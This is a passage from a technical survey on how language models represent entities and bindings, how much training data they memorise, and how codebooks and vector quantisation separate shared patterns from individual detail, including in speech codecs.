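They marked out a cluster around the average of each individual's vectors and measured its purity and inverse purity. Purity is the share of vectors in the cluster that belong to the individual, and inverse purity is the share of the individual's vectors that fall inside the cluster. They combined the two into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high, and averaged it over names of varying difficulty. The models scored 0.8 to 0.9 on names that refer to several individuals and 0.66 to 0.8 on individuals with several names.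 The two ranges come from differently grouped data, so they do not show that the second task is harder.

The separation depends on context and appears in the early layers. In Llama-2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at the embedding layer to 0.87 at layer 8 of 32. Representations of Georgia the country and Georgia the state were mixed together at the embedding layer and clearly separate by layer 8. For individuals with several names, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.81 over the same layers and then fell, possibly because later layers prepare the prediction of the next token. Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 when an individual's names were very dissimilar, as with the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which also appears as "Taugrés".

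Twenty dimensions were enough to hold most of this information. With 20 dimensions, Llama-2 7B reached an F1 score of 0.90, only 3 per cent lower than with all 4,096. Sakata and colleagues used the labels to find the 20 dimensions that best separate the individuals. Their scores therefore measure how well identity can be read from the vectors, and the full vectors may not form such neat clusters. The researchers also excluded individuals with fewer than five mentions.

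### Tags that keep two people apart

Many names have no fixed meaning before a text begins. If a passage states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the model has to take the pairing from the passage, since its training cannot have supplied it. Yet "France" has much the same meaning whichever of the two lives there. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models solve this by adding a tag. They write the vector of attribute a in the k-th pair as

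Γ(a,k) = f(a) + b(k),

where f(a) represents the attribute itself and b(k) is the tag, which they call a binding ID vector. The k-th person's name receives a matching tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. The formula resembles the one for words, with the attribute in place of the word and the pair's number in place of the class, but it has no interaction term. If it is right, the same tag works for every country.

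Suppose that France is (3, 0, 0), Thailand is (0, 3, 0), the tag for the first pair is (0, 0, 0) and the tag for the second is (0, 0, 1). Adding the tags gives (3, 0, 0) for France and (0, 3, 1) for Thailand. If an experimenter swaps the tags, France becomes (3, 0, 1) and Thailand becomes (0, 3, 0). A model that relies on the tags should now place Bob in Paris.

Feng and Steinhardt did this with the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They estimated the difference between the two tags by subtracting the average vector of countries mentioned first from the average of countries mentioned second. They averaged over 500 passages so that differences between particular countries would cancel out. Before they exchanged any tags, the model answered 99 to 100 per cent of questions correctly. Exchanging the countries' tags reduced accuracy to 0 per cent for the first person and 3 per cent for the second,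 because the model gave each person the other's city. Exchanging the people's tags had the same effect, while exchanging both restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags also carried over between tasks. With three pairs, guessing gives 33 per cent accuracy on the question about capitals. Tags estimated from sentences about fruit gave 80 per cent, tags from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent, and tags from short biographies gave only 47 per cent. Exchanging tags worked more reliably in larger Pythia and LLaMA models. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, so models often use these tags, but not always.

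Later research revised this account. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a small set of directions that encodes the order in which people and attributes appear. Altering these directions changes which attributes the model pairs with which people, so the tag may be largely a record of order, such as "second". Order alone is not enough in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. When a Gemma model was given 20 groups of items, a group's position determined the answer at the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour in the middle.

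Gur-Arieh and colleagues found two further mechanisms by transplanting a vector from one run into another. The original text states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The transplanted vector comes from a text in which Ann is second in the list and loves pie. The model is then asked what Ann loves. If the vector carries Ann's position, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original. If it carries her name (the lexical mechanism), the model should answer "ale". If it points directly to the answer already found (the reflexive mechanism), the model should answer "pie". Models used all three, relying more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms in the middle of a list. A combined description of the three had 95 per cent agreement with the models' predicted probabilities.

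A single token can also hold information about two people. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each with a description that implied a trait, such as "patient" or "brave", without naming it. At the ends of sentences about one character, a probe could read that character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy. The two traits lay in largely separate directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

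The model used both slots to answer who came after Alice and to detect that neighbouring characters had opposite traits. For a direct question, such as the name of the tall character, it used only the current-entity slot, although a linear probe could also find the answer in the other slot.

The gap affects answers when a sentence's grammar pairs one word with two people. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", for example, "food" is paired with both Alice and Bob. The open models that Bogdan and Lindsey tested performed close to chance on such sentences. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, handled them correctly, though how they do so is unknown.

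### When training produces a shared rule

A network could also memorise how each token behaves without forming a general tag. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, looked for the conditions that determine which of these happens. They trained small transformers to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB, built from arbitrary tokens. To test for a general rule, they computed the third token's average vector for each pattern, then subtracted one pattern's average from a trained model's vector and added the other's. If the model represents the rule separately from the tokens, its answer should switch to the other pattern.

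The answer almost never switched with 200 training examples and always switched with 100,000. It also switched more often when there were more different tokens, from 5 per cent of cases with 100 tokens to nearly all cases with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised the rate from 5 to 95 per cent. The rate fell from 98 per cent to near zero when every token appeared in only one role during training, which meant the model could succeed by learning each token's role.

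Models trained on small vocabularies did eventually learn a general rule if training continued long after they had solved the task. Network type mattered much less, since plain networks without attention also learned the rule. On a second task, pairing individuals with attributes, data diversity again determined whether networks developed tags like those of Feng and Steinhardt.

A person who learns that robins have a certain kind of bone will expect it in sparrows more than in whales. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models trained only to predict the next token extend properties in the same way. They invented eight creatures with made-up names and arranged them in a tree with four pairs, two groups of four, and one group of eight. Members of each pair or group shared properties, which also had made-up names. The researchers then trained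 Pythia and OLMo 2 models further, with sentences stating these properties forming 2 to 4 per cent of the text.

One property appeared in the training text only with the creature "bisder", never with its partner, "ruper". After training, the models gave a higher probability to sentences that assigned this property to "ruper" than to sentences that assigned "ruper" the properties of more distant creatures. The probability was still lower than for "bisder", so the property remained partly tied to "bisder". When Sobotka and colleagues removed the pair's shared properties from the training text, the models no longer gave the "bisder" property a higher probability for "ruper" than the properties of more distant creatures. A model therefore extends a new property based on similarities it has already learned from other properties.

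The creatures' vectors showed the same structure. A clustering method did not find the tree in them before the additional training, but afterwards it recovered the tree exactly from OLMo 2 1B and almost exactly from Pythia 160M. Once the training no longer included sentences about the creatures, the models gradually lost the tendency to extend properties along the tree.

More general training beforehand strengthened the effect, but larger models showed less of it when given the same sentences. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can store every fact separately before it gains anything from grouping the creatures. The larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster, which fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

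Learning one grouping made it harder to learn another. Models that learned one tree and then a conflicting one for the same creatures extended properties along the second tree less well than models that had learned only the second. A prompt had more influence, and after it repeated sentences supporting a different grouping enough times, the models extended properties according to that grouping. These results all come from eight invented creatures in a regular tree without exceptions.

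### Exceptions and context

Real categories have exceptions, and whether a property applies often depends on circumstances. Airplanes are fast, and so are red airplanes, but not airplanes with broken engines. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) tested such distinctions in twelve Pythia and OLMo 3 models, using 199 pairs of a category and a property. They compared the probability the models assigned to the property, such as "fast", after different descriptions of the category.

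The models often extended a property too far. They should give "fast" a higher probability after "red airplanes are" than after a mention of broken engines, but across models this happened in only 45 to 58 per cent of pairs, close to chance. Larger models were no better at this. They more often gave the bare statement at least as high a probability as one with an irrelevant detail, in up to 96 per cent of pairs compared with 71 per cent for the smallest model, but a model that had memorised only the bare statement would also pass that test. A helpful detail, such as strong engines, should raise the probability above that of the bare statement, and it did so in 82 per cent of pairs for the smallest model but only about half for the largest.

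Mun and colleagues also examined the models' training text. Pairs that appear in the text mostly as plain rules, such as hamsters being nocturnal, were among those the models handled worst. Most of the correlations were too weak to be statistically significant, and other differences between such varied documents could have produced them. To isolate the effect of each way of stating a fact, Mun and colleagues trained a 68-million-parameter model on children's stories with two invented facts added, that "valins" are poor and "pezzdens" are fast.

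The model learned something different from each way of stating the facts. After training on plain repetition, it rated the bare statement at least as probable as one with an irrelevant detail in 90 per cent of tests, but a supporting detail raised the probability in only 3 per cent. After training on sentences that explained when the property holds, a supporting detail raised the probability in 62 per cent of tests, but the bare statement rated at least as high as one with an irrelevant detail in only 35 per cent. Training only on exceptions reduced this last figure to 17 per cent, so the model had largely lost the general rule. The model did best overall when trained on a mixture of all the forms, passing 51 per cent of the tests, compared with 47 per cent after repetition alone. Even then, it rarely ranked a member with a weakened claim to the property, such as a fast thing with a broken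 part, above one described as the opposite.

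## How many bits a language model spends on single training texts

A language model can continue "one, two, three, four" because the sequence is common knowledge, but it can reliably complete a stranger's telephone number only if it has stored that number. Testing whether a model can recite a text doesn't separate these cases, and it misses texts that the model has stored only in part. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation by compression instead. It measures information in the model's weights, whereas the previous sections dealt with the vectors that a model computes from its input.

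### Bits saved on one text

A language model assigns a probability p to any text, and a standard coding method can use the model to encode that text in about −log2 p bits. A text with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. If a trained model shortens the code for a text, it must contain information that helps predict that text.

Some of that information is general knowledge of the language, which would help with any text. Morris and colleagues subtract it by computing the code length under a reference model as well, which represents what one can know about such texts in general:

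memorised bits = max(0, bits under the reference model − bits under the trained model).

This quantity is called unintended memorisation, and generalisation is the saving due to general knowledge. Taking the maximum with zero handles texts that the trained model predicts worse than the reference model does, since a compressor with access to both would use the reference model for those texts.

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to an invented language with 60 tokens and sentences of six tokens. Encoding a sentence without any knowledge of the language takes 6 × log2 60 = 35.44 bits. The grammar allows 2 × 10⁶ equally likely sentences, so encoding one with perfect knowledge of the grammar takes log2(2 × 10⁶) = 20.93 bits. Knowing the grammar saves 14.51 bits on every sentence. If a trained model encodes one particular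 sentence in 8 bits, the further saving of 12.93 bits is specific to that sentence. As in the two-part code, a general rule covers what the sentences share, and the remaining bits identify one of them.

The reference is exact for an invented language, because the true probabilities of its texts are known. Nobody knows the true probabilities of real texts, so the reference has to be another language model, and the result depends on which model is used. General knowledge that a weak reference lacks will count as memorisation, and a reference trained on the same text can hide memorisation.

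### Capacity measured on random strings

Morris and colleagues trained models on strings of random tokens to find out how much a model can store. One random string doesn't help predict another, so there is no shared part to learn, and every bit the model stores is information about an individual string. A token drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones carries 11 bits, so a string of 64 such tokens carries 704 bits. As the number of training strings grows, the total number of memorised bits rises and then levels off at the model's capacity.

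The models were GPT-style transformers with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, with a fitted slope of 3.64 bits per parameter. Models trained with 16-bit numbers averaged 3.51 bits per parameter, and those trained with 32-bit numbers averaged 3.83. Doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9 per cent, so most of the extra digits did not store training data.

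At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can hold 360 million bits, or 45 megabytes, while its weights take up 200 megabytes at 16 bits each. A model with one million parameters could store about 5,170 random strings of 704 bits in full. If it trained on 20,000 of them, it could hold an average of 182 bits about each one, roughly a quarter of the string.

### Other tasks and larger models

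The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on how long it is trained. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the measurement on a model with 2.2 million parameters that they had first trained on Wikipedia text. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000. The amount was still growing by a few per cent with each doubling of training time, so 3.95 is a lower bound on what the model can store.

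Capacity also depends on what the model has to learn. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers to give a randomly assigned one-token answer to each short input, and found a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li had found about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts about people when training repeated each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit with 100 repetitions.

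*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026), which reports those figures, argues that earlier studies underestimated transformers because they trained too briefly and tuned too few settings. Basareh and colleagues presented each fact up to 40,000 times and looked for the narrowest one-layer network that could learn every fact without error. The necessary width (the number of values in each vector) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This is compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter because most of the parameters were in a table with a separate vector for each token, and every person or thing in the facts had its own token. With 49,920 facts, the table contained about 316,000 parameters and the rest of the network 4,617. Counting all the parameters, they found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest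 sets of facts, with signs of levelling off. Their result therefore changes the account of how the network scales more than it changes the estimate of total storage.

None of these experiments measured the capacity of a large production model. A model with 690 billion parameters would be 100,000 times larger than the largest one in the random-string experiment. The largest model Tan and colleagues used was a pretrained one with 1.5 billion parameters, but they trained only a small add-on to it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a closed model's parameter count from its factual knowledge, and cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier research. Based on that range alone, the largest estimate of a model's size would be twice the smallest.

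### When real text exceeds the capacity

Real texts share vocabulary, grammar and subject matter. Morris and colleagues found that models memorised more bits as the set of training texts grew, until the set reached the models' capacity. Beyond that point, the models memorised fewer bits and began to generalise.

Compression may explain this. Suppose that storing a spelling rule takes 1,000 bits and saves one bit in each of 100,000 texts. Using the same 1,000 bits to store details of a single text saves at most 1,000 bits. A model with spare capacity can store both, but a full one reduces its total loss by replacing the details with the rule. The models still memorised some texts, especially those with rare words, which general rules predict badly.

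The first version of the paper called the change that begins when capacity is full "grokking", but the abstract of the later conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, does not use the term. Song and Ye found that models did not need to fill their capacity before generalising in arithmetic with remainders, the task on which researchers usually study grokking. Small transformers learned the general rule at once, even though they had ample capacity to memorise the training answers. Larger ones memorised first, starting at roughly the size where they could fit random answers as fast as they could learn the rule.

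The time needed to memorise random answers depended mainly on the share of the model's capacity they required. Song and Ye's fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data when the answers require a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they require half. Arithmetic, unlike ordinary text, has a short exact rule, so the result doesn't rule out Morris and colleagues' account for text.

Developers often follow a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model can then store an average of at most 0.18 bits per token, or 11.5 bits for a 64-token passage, even if it stores nothing else. The amount stored varies widely between passages, partly because some are repeated. Tan and colleagues inserted random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits, into the data used to further train a model with 500 million parameters. After three passes through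 the data, the model had stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found the same tendency in verbatim recitation, which increased with the number of copies of a text, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 appear to have memorised most or all of several books, but that most models memorised little of other books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered two novels almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a production model, though the researchers tested only 14 books. These results show how much a large model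 can store about one text, but not its capacity per parameter.

### Detecting whether a text was in the training set

If a model needs fewer bits for its training texts than for similar new ones, an outsider may be able to tell which texts it trained on. Researchers call this membership inference. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts how well membership inference works from the ratio of the model's capacity to the dataset's size, and checked the formula on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Membership inference approaches random guessing as the dataset outgrows the model's capacity.

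In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a more powerful method that needs much more computation. They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random halves of text collections, so that about half of the models were trained on any given text. They then checked whether a further model's loss on that text was more typical of the models trained on it or of the others. Their main score, the AUC, is the probability that a random training text ranks above a random text not used in training, so guessing gives 0.5.

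After one pass through the data at 20 tokens per parameter, the score ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, with no steady trend across model sizes. Repeating texts made them easier to detect. With the same amount of training, a model with 44 million parameters scored 0.620 after one pass through its training texts and 0.744 after two passes through half of them. With dataset size fixed, larger models were easier to attack, which fits the capacity account.

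For a model with 140 million parameters, detection worked best when the dataset had about a million texts, and worse with many fewer or many more. The formula from Morris and colleagues instead predicts that smaller datasets always make detection easier. The results probably differ from the formula because a single pass through a small dataset ends long before the model has filled its capacity.

A text that is easy to detect can still be very hard to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues ranked as the most likely training texts of one model, 713 were in its training set. Even for the most extractable of these, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of obtaining the continuation. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the signal from one text is so weak that newer methods combine the signals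 from many texts to test whether a whole dataset was used.

### Whether rare cases require memorisation

A model's ability to memorise does not prevent it from generalising. *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (2023) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which large networks generalised well when trained on correct labels. The same kind of network could also fit completely random labels, but it did not learn to generalise from them, and error on new data rose with the share of random labels. Feldman and Zhang (2020) note in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that machine learning courses usually present memorisation as the opposite of generalisation. On this view, a model that fits a mislabelled photograph has learned nothing useful about other photographs. The results with random labels support part of this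 view.

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that good accuracy can require memorisation. He defines a learning method as memorising an example's label if the trained model gives that label when the example is in the training set but is unlikely to otherwise. This differs from counting the bits a model stores. If the training set contains two copies of a text, removing one may change nothing, in which case neither copy counts as memorised, even if the model has stored every word.

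His argument applies to data with a long tail, in which rare kinds of example together make up a large share. Suppose a classifier trains on 100,000 photographs, and 20,000 rare kinds of animal each account for one in 100,000 of all photographs, so together they make up 20 per cent. About 37 per cent of these kinds, or about 7,360, will appear exactly once in the training set, and that one photograph will be the only direct evidence of the right label. A classifier that ignores such photographs may lose up to 7.4 percentage points of accuracy on new ones, unless its general rules happen to cover these animals.

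Some single examples are errors or oddities that will never recur. The learner often can't distinguish them from useful ones, so it has to memorise both to get close to the best possible accuracy. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, points out that some memorised rare examples do not affect any test prediction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising errors can reduce accuracy when there are many, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

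Morris and colleagues observed heavy memorisation of texts with rare words, as Feldman's argument would predict, but their measure does not show whether the stored bits help with other texts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

*Memory Dial* (2026) tested the effect of memorisation more directly, by changing the training loss so that one setting controls how strongly a model memorises. On Turkish reasoning questions, raising this setting from 0 to 0.3 increased accuracy from 55.8 to 59.9 per cent on questions the model had seen, but only from 55.6 to 56.1 per cent on unseen ones. Results in Chinese were similar. More memorisation neither harmed generalisation, as the traditional view would suggest, nor clearly improved it. But an average over all unseen questions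 is a weak test of Feldman's claim, because he expects the benefit only for new cases that resemble a rare training example.

Memorisation can also cause errors on rare inputs. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scored how far each step of a model's written reasoning relied on memorised patterns. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on common inputs, but incorrect steps had higher scores on rare inputs. In three of the four tasks, scores were also higher on rare inputs than on common ones. Feldman's argument concerns rare examples in the training set, whereas a model given an unfamiliar input may apply a memorised pattern that doesn't fit it.

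## Codebooks that store common patterns once and differences separately

A codebook separates common patterns from individual details by design, whereas separating general rules from details of single texts in a language model's weights required a second model as a reference. A codebook is a list of vectors, called codes, that the sender and receiver both hold. Instead of storing a representation in full, the sender stores the number of the code most similar to it. The codebook holds each common pattern once, however many representations use it. Details specific to one representation are lost unless they are stored separately.

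### Picking the nearest code

Vector quantisation replaces a vector with the closest code in a codebook. Suppose the codebook contains the codes (3, 1), (0, 4) and (−2, 0). Their squared distances from the vector (3.2, 0.9) are 0.05, 19.85 and 27.85, so (3, 1) replaces it. Recording which of K codes was nearest takes log2 K bits, or 10 bits for 1,024 codes, no matter how many numbers each vector contains. Every vector closer to (3, 1) than to any other code gets the same replacement, so the difference of (0.2, −0.1) is lost.

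Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built this step into a neural network called the VQ-VAE. An encoder turns an image or a recording into vectors, the codebook replaces each vector with its nearest code, and a decoder reconstructs the input from the codes. An image of 128 by 128 pixels, with three 8-bit colour values per pixel, takes 393,216 bits. The VQ-VAE encoded it as a grid of 32 by 32 codes from a list of 512. At 9 bits per code, the grid takes 9,216 bits, about 43 times fewer, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

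Picking a code is difficult to train because it has no useful gradient. Training calculates how a small change in each number would change the error. But (3.21, 0.9) selects the same code as (3.2, 0.9), so a small change in the encoder's output doesn't affect the decoder. Van den Oord and colleagues solve this by copying the gradient. They calculate how the error would change if the decoder's input (3, 1) moved, then adjust the encoder as if its output had been (3, 1). If a larger first number would reduce the error, training increases the 3.2, and after many such steps the vector may select a different code. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes this method as biased but effective.

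The copied gradient bypasses the codes, so they need a term of their own. If z is the encoder's output and e is the chosen code, the quantity to minimise is

reconstruction error + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²,

where sg means that training treats the vector in brackets as a constant. The middle term moves the code towards the vectors that selected it. The last term, called the commitment loss, moves the encoder's outputs towards their codes. Without it, according to *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019), the outputs can grow without limit. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and got similar results with values from 0.1 to 2.

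If the vectors (3.2, 0.9), (2.8, 1.3) and (3.3, 1.1) all select the code (3, 1), the middle term is smallest when the code equals their average, (3.1, 1.1). Each code therefore moves towards the average of the vectors assigned to it, which represents what they share. A codebook of 512 codes can hold 512 such averages.

### Why some codes fall out of use

In many trained codebooks, a large share of the codes never match any vector. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the encoder, which keeps changing during training. Suppose the code (0, 4) serves vectors near (0.2, 3.8). Over several training steps on other inputs, the encoder changes and those vectors drift to (1.9, 2.2). They are now closer to the code (3, 1), at a squared distance of 2.65, than to (0, 4), at 6.85. Training moves only the codes that match some vector, so (0, 4) stays where it is and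 may never match a vector again.

Lu and colleagues measured the effect on photographs of faces. With a standard method and 64 numbers per code, the network used 66 per cent of a codebook with 64 codes but only 3 per cent of one with 1,024. The larger codebook had about 31 codes in use, compared with 42 in the smaller one, and its reconstructions were slightly worse. One of their proposed remedies also moves the codes that no vector selected, moving those closer to the current vector more. All 1,024 codes then stayed in use, and a standard measure of the mismatch between original and reconstructed images fell from 25.8 to 17.4. Larger training batches also helped, because more codes receive an update at each step. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) reports that reconstruction improves if training resets neglected codes to averages of recent encoder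 outputs.

A codebook can lose the differences between vectors even when every code is used. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) gives an example in which nearly all the vectors are assigned to one code and the few that remain are spread across the others. Most of the vectors then become identical, much as they would if a single average replaced the whole collection.

### Coding what is left over

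Residual quantisation encodes some of the difference that the first code leaves out. The first codebook approximates the vector (3.2, 0.9) as (3, 1), leaving a difference of (0.2, −0.1). A second codebook, trained on such differences, might contain the code (0.25, −0.1). The decoder adds the two codes to get (3.25, 0.9), which reduces the squared error from 0.05 to 0.0025. Each further codebook could approximate the error that remains.

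With eight stages of 1,024 codes each, a vector takes 8 × 10 = 80 bits to store. Storing 256 numbers at 16 bits each would take 4,096 bits, about 51 times as many. The eight lists contain 8,192 codes in total but allow 2⁸⁰ combinations, far more than any single list could hold.

Like the prototype in the two-part code, the shared list must also be stored. At 16 bits per number, eight codebooks of 1,024 codes with 256 numbers each take up about 33.6 million bits. Since each encoded vector saves 4,016 bits, the codebooks reduce total storage only after roughly 8,400 vectors.

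The early codes describe what a vector has in common with many others, while the later ones describe more of how it differs from them. But the later codes also come from a shared list, which contains the differences that were common in training. A vector that differs from its first code in an unusual way will still have a large error after several stages.

### Codebooks inside a language model

A codebook can also help researchers interpret a model, since a short list of codes is easier to examine than a continuous vector. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) places codebooks inside transformers. The method replaces a layer's activation vector with the sum of the k codes most similar to it by cosine similarity. It picks all k codes at once, whereas residual quantisation fits each code to what the previous ones left over. Each code is either on or off, while a sparse autoencoder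 also gives each of its directions a variable strength.

Eight codes from a list of 10,000 carry at most 91 bits. The larger of their two language models has 16 attention heads in each layer, so with a codebook for each head, a layer's attention can pass on up to 1,456 bits, compared with 16,384 for a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits. The codebooks restrict only what attention heads and other components add to the residual stream. Information already in the stream, such as which word the model has just read, can continue unchanged.

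Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to trained models and then continued training. The larger model's next-token accuracy fell to 31 per cent when they trained only the codebooks, compared with about 46 per cent when they trained the whole network. The codes therefore describe an altered network, and the original may have worked differently.

Tamkin and colleagues' first test used artificial data in which they knew every feature. A machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, moves at random from each state to one of 10 permitted successors. A small transformer with 128 numbers per vector received only the digits and had to continue the sequence. The researchers found codes that activated almost only for one state, such as 40. On average, 97.1 per cent of such a code's activations occurred in its state, compared with 70.5 per cent for the best matching neuron. When the researchers replaced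 these codes with those of a different state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to that state's successors.

The model with the clearest codes had lost much of its accuracy. When every component used one code at a time, it made permitted moves 63.7 per cent of the time, compared with 96.8 per cent for the original network and 10 per cent for guessing. Allowing 128 codes at once raised this to 95.8 per cent, but a sum of 128 codes is much harder to interpret.

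In later layers, several states often shared a code. States that shared a code led to more similar predictions than random pairs of states did. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that in these layers the network stops identifying the state and starts preparing its prediction. If so, the codebook kept the differences between states for as long as the network needed them.

The loss of accuracy was smaller on ordinary text. A model with 410 million parameters, trained further on Wikipedia articles, predicted 50.5 per cent of tokens correctly without codebooks, 48.4 per cent with 64 codes per attention head, and 46.7 per cent with eight. A model with 160 million parameters and no codebooks scored 46.8 per cent, so using eight codes per head reduced accuracy about as much as shrinking the model by more than half. The codebooks also slowed the larger model's text generation to half its normal speed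 or less.

To control the topic of a model's text, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of a passage and checked by hand which topics they matched. They then switched these codes on while the model generated text. The table shows the percentage of texts that mentioned the topic.

| Topic | No change | One code replaced per codebook | All codes replaced |
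|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Film | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Song | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

The codes therefore influence what the model writes. But the strongest version also deletes whatever else those attention heads would have passed on. A simple word-based classifier identified the topics, so the percentages don't measure how good the texts were.

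More recent methods avoid retraining the language model. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) trains a separate encoder, codebook and decoder on the frozen model's vectors. Each concept is the average of the encoded vectors that share a code. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) found that one word can receive different codes in different contexts. In a negative film review, "entertainment" received a code with 91 per cent of its tokens from negative reviews. In a positive review, it received a different code, with 97 per cent of its tokens from positive reviews.

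Some researchers now use codebooks to train language models rather than to interpret them. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) averages the vectors of neighbouring tokens and trains the model to predict the codes of the next average. It cuts each averaged vector into segments and gives each segment its own codebook. For example, eight segments with 64 codes each would require 512 stored codes and allow 64⁸ (about 280 trillion) combinations. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) uses the same design.

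### Separating words from voices

In speech, common and individual information are unusually easy to separate. Two people reading the same sentence aloud produce the same words in different voices. Within each recording, the words change from moment to moment while the voice stays much the same. A speech codec, which compresses and reconstructs recordings, can therefore represent a recording as a sequence of content codes from a list shared by all speakers, plus a single vector for the voice.

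The VQ-VAE already worked in a similar way. Van den Oord and colleagues trained it on recordings of 109 people and gave the decoder each speaker's identity. When they encoded one person's speech and gave the decoder another person's identity, it produced the same words in the second person's voice. In a separate test, they matched each of 128 codes, learned without transcripts, with the speech sound it most often accompanied. These matches identified the correct sound 49.3 per cent of the time, compared with 7.2 per cent for always guessing the most common sound.

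They concluded that the codes had left out speaker-specific information. A convincing change of voice can't establish this, because the decoder may rely on the speaker identity it is given even if the codes still contain traces of the original speaker. Training a speaker recogniser on the content codes alone would test this directly.

In *Kanade*, Huang, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) ran this test on their own codec and three others. Kanade uses representations from WavLM, a network pretrained on speech. It computes the content codes from deep layers, which mostly reflect the words, and the voice vector from shallow layers, which reflect more of the speaker. There are 12.5 or 25 content codes per second, each with 12,800 possible values, so the 12.5-code version uses about 171 bits per second. The voice vector describes the whole recording at once, so repeating its information in the limited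 content codes would gain little.

Kanade rounds each number to a fixed grid instead of learning its codes, and each grid point is a code. This avoids the problem of unused codes described above. With an ordinary learned codebook, a speech recogniser got 25.8 per cent of words wrong in the reconstructed audio, up from 3.5 per cent with the fixed grid.

To measure leakage, Huang and colleagues trained recognisers to decide whether two recordings come from the same person. The equal error rate is a recogniser's error rate when it is set to wrongly accept and wrongly reject speakers equally often. A perfect recogniser scores 0 per cent and guessing scores 50 per cent, so a high rate for the content codes means that little of the voice has leaked into them.

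| Codec | Content codes only | Voice vector only |
|---|---|---|
| FACodec | 8.9% | 37.0% |
| TiCodec | 13.4% | 43.0% |
| BiCodec | 38.7% | 19.7% |
| Kanade, 12.5 codes per second | 44.1% | 6.6% |
| Kanade, 25 codes per second | 36.2% | 7.0% |

The content codes of FACodec and TiCodec identify the speaker far better than their voice vectors do, although their designers intended the opposite. Kanade's slower version comes closest to a clean separation, but its error rate of 44.1 per cent is still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The faster version uses twice as many codes and leaks more than BiCodec. A recogniser identified the speaker from its content codes correctly only 0.3 per cent of the time, which on its own would have suggested almost no leakage.

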